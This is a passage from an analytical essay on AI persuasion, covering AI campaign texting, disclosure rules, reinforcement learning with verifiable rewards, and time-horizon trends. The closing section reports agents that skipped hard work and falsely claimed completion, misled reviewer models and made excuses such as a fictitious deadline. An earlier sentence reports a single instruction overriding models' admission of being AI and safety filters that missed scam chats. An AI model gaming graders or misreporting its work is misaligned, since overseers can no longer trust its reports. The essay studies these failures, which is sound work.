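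Response rates to AI text messages support the same conclusion. In one campaign that Tadepalli cites, 1.7% of targeted voters replied. A vendor interviewed for NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* gave a higher reply rate, 5% to 10%, and said that 10% to 20% of those who replied exchanged ten or more texts. Even by the vendor's figures, only 0.5% to 2% of recipients exchanged that many. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports a similar share for a Wisconsin Supreme Court race, where a group messaged more than a million voters and had over 10,000 conversations.

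Such low rates could hide a very strong effect. Suppose an AI moves everyone who talks with it by 13 points, as in the laboratory, and 1% of recipients talk with it. The average shift across all recipients is then 0.13 points, far too small for an election poll to detect. The real figure could be even lower, because people who answer a campaign's texts may already support its candidate.

Models could therefore be just as persuasive in the field as in the laboratory, despite the missing effects. The campaigns also didn't test whether a model could sustain a long argument, because most people who received the texts never reached the first argument.

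### Trust, rules and influence that nobody measures

Borrowers were no quicker to hang up on the AI than on a person, so access can't explain the debt collectors' results. But when borrowers answered a first call, the share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with the AI than with a person, and those who did promise the AI were less likely to keep their word. Choi and colleagues suggest that people may not feel they owe a machine anything.

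In one sales experiment, AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient human callers did, but made 80% fewer sales if they began by disclosing that they were AI. In another field study, *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations*, AI loan collectors did not disclose that they were AI. They outperformed human collectors by 49% to 94% when the AI displayed emotion that suited the situation.

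This seems to conflict with Tomaino's finding that people are easier to persuade when they think they are talking with an AI. But his participants lost nothing by changing their minds about when to exercise. People may change an opinion more readily when talking with a machine but feel less obliged to act on its requests. If so, distrust of AI should matter most in long attempts to persuade people to make sacrifices, which experiments rarely cover.

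Disclosure rules could therefore reduce campaigns' success. According to NPR, North Dakota and California require campaigns to tell recipients in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant. But these rules do little to stop people who ignore them. Gressel and colleagues needed only one instruction to override the models' tendency to admit to being AI, and the safety filters they tested flagged none of the romance-scam conversations.

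Campaigns may also not have tried very hard yet. One texting company, Convos, told NPR that it had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and about half of its target of 100 by the summer of 2026. Some campaigns were reluctant; CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a West Virginia candidate who called himself "personally pretty against AI" and agonized before deciding to use chatbots. Most of the spending that Tadepalli found went to ads rather than the conversations that made models persuasive in the laboratory. A few more election cycles would test this explanation.

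Some influence would not appear in Tadepalli's evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter who asked Claude about the mayoral primary and was advised to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass. She started the conversation, so Claude didn't have to get her attention. But no campaign paid for the advice, and if different voters get different recommendations, the effects could cancel out in the totals. Tadepalli's evidence also excludes scams, because he deliberately limits his search to politics and social media. The scam workers' daily use of ChatGPT is the clearest sign here that criminals find AI useful for persuasion, although it doesn't show how many more victims they deceive.

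### Which explanations need persuasion to be special

Three of the proposed explanations would apply equally well if the real divide were between short and long tasks. Errors accumulate over any long chain of dependent steps and make it more likely to fail, including in the last stage of a scam. Results that take a long time to appear are hard to grade, whether the goal is a research finding or a lasting change in someone's opinion. Records of long work are scarce for both skills, since campaigns rarely publish the months of phone calls and abandoned plans behind a victory. All three explanations predict that models will be much weaker at running a persuasive campaign than at persuading someone in a single conversation.

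Three of the explanations depend on persuasion being special: training text contains abundant argument, models learn how readers react, and raters reward convincing answers. These explanations have less to account for when persuasion is compared with autonomous tasks of similar length. The remaining evidence is a lead of roughly seven months on short tasks and one small study of a week's texting. The choice of human baseline could account for much of that lead. Moravec's paradox doesn't explain why length matters, since a 14-minute repair and a 27-hour repair require skills that are equally recent in evolutionary terms.

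To test the two groups of explanations against each other, researchers could give a current model and a team of professional fundraisers the same list of strangers, the same budget and a month to raise money. If task length matters more than whether the task is persuasion, the model's advantage over the fundraisers should be smaller than in a single chat, or disappear. If persuasion is special, the model should keep most of its lead, even though it has to decide whom to contact and when to ask.

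## Has reinforcement learning on coding and agent tasks reversed the pattern?

Reinforcement learning has erased most of the lead that models' persuasive skill had over their autonomous competence on software tasks that a program can check, and may have reversed it. Persuasion still leads on work that is hard to check. Developers began large-scale training with verifiable rewards in 2024 and 2025, around the time that agents' time horizons started growing faster. This training is the obvious candidate for the cause because it rewards models for completing the task rather than for producing a result people like.

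### How the training works

The model attempts the same task several times, often 8 or 16, and picks each token partly at random so the attempts differ. An automatic check then gives each attempt a reward r, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

The next step compares each attempt with the rest of its group. In group relative policy optimization, an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in 2024, attempt i receives the advantage

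A_i = (r_i − m) / s

where m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. If one of eight attempts passes, m is 0.125 and s is 0.33. The successful attempt then has an advantage of 2.65, and each failure has one of −0.38. Older methods needed a second neural network to estimate how well the model should be expected to do, but here the group average serves that purpose.

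| Passes out of eight | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

The rarer result, whether success or failure, leads to the larger adjustment. A model that usually fails therefore learns mostly from its occasional successes.

Finally, training adjusts the parameters to make every token in an above-average attempt more likely and every token in a below-average one less likely. A single lucky success could distort the model, so the algorithm limits how far each round can move a token's probability, often to about 20% of its starting value. If a token started at 10%, the algorithm stops rewarding increases beyond 12% in that round. The model then makes new attempts, and the process repeats.

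### From single answers to long tasks

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, made the method famous on questions with a single correct answer, but the gains were much smaller on software. DeepSeek compared R1 with V3, an ordinary assistant built from the same pretrained model. On a 2024 mathematics competition, V3 scored 39.2% and R1 scored 79.8%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, V3 scored 42.0% and R1 scored 49.2%. DeepSeek said it had done little reinforcement learning on software tasks because they take a long time to test.

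For an agent, an attempt is a whole run instead of a single answer. The agent works in its own copy of a software project until it decides it has finished. The check then tests the project as the agent left it, so a confident summary of a broken program earns nothing. Training skips the text that the tools returned, since the model didn't write it, and gives every token the model wrote the same advantage.

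Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of training on a 72-billion-parameter open model. After fine-tuning on its own successful runs, the model solved 20% of SWE-bench Verified. Reinforcement learning on software tasks raised that to 39%. No stronger model supplied examples, so the improvement can't have come from imitating one.

METR's success curve gives a rough idea of how large that gain is. If tasks stay the same length, a change in success rate implies a change in time horizon:

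new horizon / old horizon = (new odds / old odds)^(1/β)

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. With GPT-5's β of 0.8, going from 20% to 39% makes the horizon 3.2 times as long, which equals about a year of progress at the old rate of one doubling every seven months. The difference between V3 and R1 on the same test equals less than four months of progress. These conversions are rough because SWE-bench Verified isn't METR's test. The agent had also been trained on the kind of task used to test it, so its gains on other work were probably smaller.

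### How much of the speed-up it explains

Spending on this training grew quickly. DeepSeek said it spent $294,000 turning its pretrained model into R1, about 5% of the $5.6 million it had spent on V3. By July 2025, xAI was describing Grok 4's reinforcement learning as on the scale of pretraining. These are only two companies, but if other developers scaled up similarly, agents' progress should have sped up.

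It did, and the best evidence that reinforcement learning was involved comes from Epoch AI. Epoch fitted eight possible growth curves to earlier results on each of four measures of ability, then checked how well the curves predicted later results. On three of the measures, including METR's time horizon, two separate trends described the results best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

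The fourth measure, based on a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. If so, progress sped up only where models had practiced, as we would expect if practice was the cause. However, WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect.

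The timing fits less neatly. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, dates the acceleration to early 2024 on both METR's measure and Epoch AI's general capabilities index, but OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model until September 2024. Either the date is a few months off, which is possible with so few models, or something else started the acceleration.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) dated most of the speedup to 2025. He calculated that horizons had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. He had thought that a large expansion of reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. He concluded that progress had been about 50% faster than before, but that the larger training runs had produced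 no very large jumps.

The choice of tasks also affects the apparent speed-up. When METR (2026) replaced its task set in January, the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models themselves had not changed. The estimate for the whole period stayed at about 196 days. The interval around the 165-day estimate (129 to 211 days) already included 131, so METR's data are compatible with both a modest acceleration and a large one.

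Several other causes could have contributed:

- Models began writing out long chains of reasoning and using much more computation to answer. Epoch AI warns that these changes arrived in the same few months as heavier reinforcement learning, so trends alone can't separate them. They aren't fully independent causes either, because reinforcement learning is a large part of what taught models to use long reasoning well.
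- Developers added agent traces before post-training, which improved scores in controlled tests by a few points.
- AI systems began to speed up AI research itself.

The third cause applies mainly to the past year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own research work probably caused most of this acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

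Even if METR is right, AI research assistants can't explain why agents improved faster in 2025 than in 2023, because the slower period in METR's comparison runs from March 2024 to October 2025. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) attributes part of the recent speed-up to progress becoming easier, and gives reinforcement learning as his example. AI research assistants can also help with reinforcement learning by building training tasks and fixing training software.

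*METR Time Horizons* predicted that the doubling time for models' time horizons would return to seven months in 2026 or 2027. If progress was fast because reinforcement learning started from a small share of spending, it should slow once that share is too large to grow tenfold again. Two years at the faster pace would still leave horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues still put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, so the slowdown hadn't appeared. Some other cause may have taken over, or reinforcement learning may have had more room to grow than the forecast assumed.

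The before-and-after experiments show that this training can greatly improve coding agents. The trends are consistent with it being the main cause of the agents' gains in 2025, but neither the experiments nor the trends show what share of those gains it produced.

### What happened to persuasion

Models also became more persuasive between 2024 and 2026, but little evidence links this to training on verifiable rewards. The best-documented gain between two versions of a model was GPT-4o's 3.5-point increase in persuasiveness between August 2024 and March 2025. GPT-4o answers without writing out its reasoning first, so it isn't one of the reasoning models this training produced.

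Early tests of reasoning models found no large gain in persuasion. OpenAI's system card for o3-mini, a safety report from January 2025, describes a test in which people compared AI-written arguments with human replies from r/ChangeMyView. GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini all scored between roughly the 80th and 90th percentiles of human writers. Reasoning training had greatly raised scores in competition mathematics. But the persuasion test used only single written arguments, and models already near the top of a percentile scale have little room to improve.

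That kind of evidence became scarcer after April 2025, when OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories its safety framework requires it to track. Its later system cards are therefore a poor source of evidence about trends.

In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested both older and newer models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. Their headline results average the models together, so they don't show how much the newer ones gained. When the models are ranked individually, Opus 4.6 consistently did best, beating Opus 4.1, which the same company released six months earlier. But it also beat GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, which are about as new and come from companies that also use reinforcement learning heavily, so a model's developer seems to matter as well as its age.

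The best persuaders may not have used the skill that reinforcement learning improved most, which is writing out reasoning before replying. The AI replied in under a second, which left almost no time to do this. If Opus 4.6's training did make it more persuasive, the benefit was in its immediate replies, perhaps because it recalled facts more reliably.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared recent models in two survey experiments with about 19,000 people and also found only small differences between the leaders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved attitudes by 0.575 points on the study's scale, GPT-5 by 0.562 and Gemini 3 by 0.519. The standard errors, which ranged from 0.077 to 0.167, were larger than these gaps, so the order of the three models could easily be due to chance.

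Whether GPT or Claude did better depended on the instructions, while Grok came last with both:

| Model | Effect with a plain instruction | Effect when told to use information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.403 | 0.253 |
| Claude | 0.261 | 0.387 |
| Grok | 0.211 | 0.252 |

Telling Claude to use information made it about 50% more persuasive, but the same instruction made GPT over a third less persuasive. The information instruction that Hackenburg and colleagues used may likewise have suited Claude better than GPT-5.4. If so, Opus 4.6 ranked first partly because of the instruction. A fair comparison of model generations would have to use the best instruction for each model.

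Reinforcement learning could make models more persuasive if developers rewarded them for changing people's opinions. The UK AI Security Institute's policy prevents Hackenburg and colleagues from releasing most of their transcripts, partly because someone could use transcripts labeled with their persuasive effects to train a persuasion model. Developers training coding models, by contrast, can download thousands of tasks with tests attached.

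### Why the two kinds of progress are hard to compare

Points on an attitude scale and doublings of task length have no common unit. The attitude scale stops at 100, so a listener who starts at 60 can move up by at most 40 points, but tasks can always get longer. An agent whose horizon grows from one hour to 27 hours has nearly doubled it five times. A persuader with a 7-point effect couldn't double it five times, because the effect would have to reach 224 points.

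Dividing each lead by the usual difference between people, as Morris and colleagues do for other skills, removes the units but makes leads look larger in skills where people differ little. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that persuaders within a group differed in skill by a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points. The AI's 4.6-point lead over the debaters is therefore more than six standard deviations, mainly because the standard deviation is so small. Programmers differ much more, so a coding agent would have to be many times better than the average programmer to earn the same score.

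The fairest comparison available is cruder. It asks whether models beat skilled people at tasks of the same length.

### Has the order reversed?

Models now usually match or beat skilled people at coding and optimization, on tasks of up to several working days. The corresponding persuasion result comes from a 14-minute chat, and the AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared at human speed. These results support the view that the order has reversed, but the coding results cover only tasks that a program could score. In OpenAI's records of its researchers' work, agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they attempted alone.

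Others might accept that both skills rose but hold that persuasion still leads. The AI's advantage in conversation is consistent across human persuaders. When Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each person's effect separately, without pulling extreme results toward the average, only 3 of 318 estimates were above the AI's by the usual significance test. Chance would have produced about 16 if the people and the AI had been equally good. No coding study shows models beating nearly every specialist, and METR's contractors were working on unfamiliar code.

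But this position depends on comparing short chats with long projects. On METR's curve, with the same β of 0.8, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete about 98% of 14-minute software tasks. The contractors completed about 74% of tasks that long when their failures are counted. Persuasion has therefore lost the seven-month lead it once had on tasks of equal length, at least for software that a program can test.

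A third position is that the main divide is now between work that is checkable and work that is hard to check. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave the best-known version in a November 2025 essay, *Verifiability*. He argued that traditional software automates what people can specify in rules, while neural networks automate what people can verify. In his account, what matters is how well an AI can practice a task, which requires that it can start over, make many attempts efficiently, and be rewarded automatically for each one. Karpathy expected rapid progress on tasks that meet these conditions, possibly beyond the best experts, and slower progress on creative and strategic work.

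Persuasion only partly meets Karpathy's conditions. A developer can restore a broken program to its original state and let the agent try again, but can't restore a listener's original opinion, so each new attempt needs a new person. But one of his examples of a verifiable goal is the amount of time people spend watching videos. Software can count minutes, purchases or donations, so some kinds of influence are almost as easy to practice as programming.

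His account fits METR's finding that models did better at coding than at designing useful tests or scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's summary, MIT Technology Review considers the main open question to be how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to other work. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied the limits of AI evaluations, wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

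Checkability doesn't explain all of the results. Progress on WeirdML didn't speed up even though a program can grade it, so progress apparently speeds up only on tasks that developers train on as well as check. At OpenAI, agents succeeded more often at monitoring training runs than at writing code to serve models, although code is easier to test. Models have also improved at designing tests, but not enough for METR's staff to find the results useful. Checkability is therefore a better predictor of where progress will be fastest than of what models can do at a given time. It also doesn't explain why models were persuasive before anyone rewarded them for persuasion.

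### When agents persuade the people checking them

Models may again rely on persuasion in autonomous work when that work is poorly checked. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt describes giving Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 large projects that were hard to check. The models often skipped parts of the work and then said they had finished. To him, they seemed to be improving faster at making work look good than at doing it.

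In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and test some extensions. It often left out substantial parts without saying so. Its reports tended to list completed steps at length, sometimes with check marks, and to play down whatever was missing. The skipped parts were usually the harder ones, where a failure would have been obvious. Yet when he asked a model directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't.

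Having a second copy of the model review the work helped only partly. Reviewers sometimes accepted a misleading report, even when told to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. Runs that cheated could get better reviews than honest runs that had accomplished more. When a reviewer did find a gap, the working model often made excuses, such as citing a deadline that didn't exist.

Greenblatt suspects that the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. If a grader detects visible failures but not missing work, an agent gets more reward for skipping a difficult step than for attempting it and failing. This resembles the mechanism in Wen and colleagues' experiments, where training against weak checks made wrong answers more convincing. Reinforcement learning teaches an agent to repair code when the tests are good, but it could teach the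 agent to persuade the grader when the tests are weak.

He also says the models barely seemed to try on conceptual and writing tasks, where a program can't help with grading. He thinks this second problem has partly separate causes. It could explain some of the models' poor results on judgment tasks, in which case those results understate what the models could do with better training.

The essay is one expert's account of his own use, not an experiment. Greenblatt acknowledged that he gives models unusually difficult work and lets them run unsupervised for long periods, which makes these faults more common, and that he can't always tell a lack of honesty from a lack of ability. Opus 4.6 was already noticeably better than Opus 4.5 at finishing what it started. He gave a 70% chance that the specific behavior he saw would be greatly reduced within a year, and a 45% chance that it would almost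 disappear. He thought similar problems were very likely to persist on work where human experts often disagree and checking an answer is nearly as hard as producing one.
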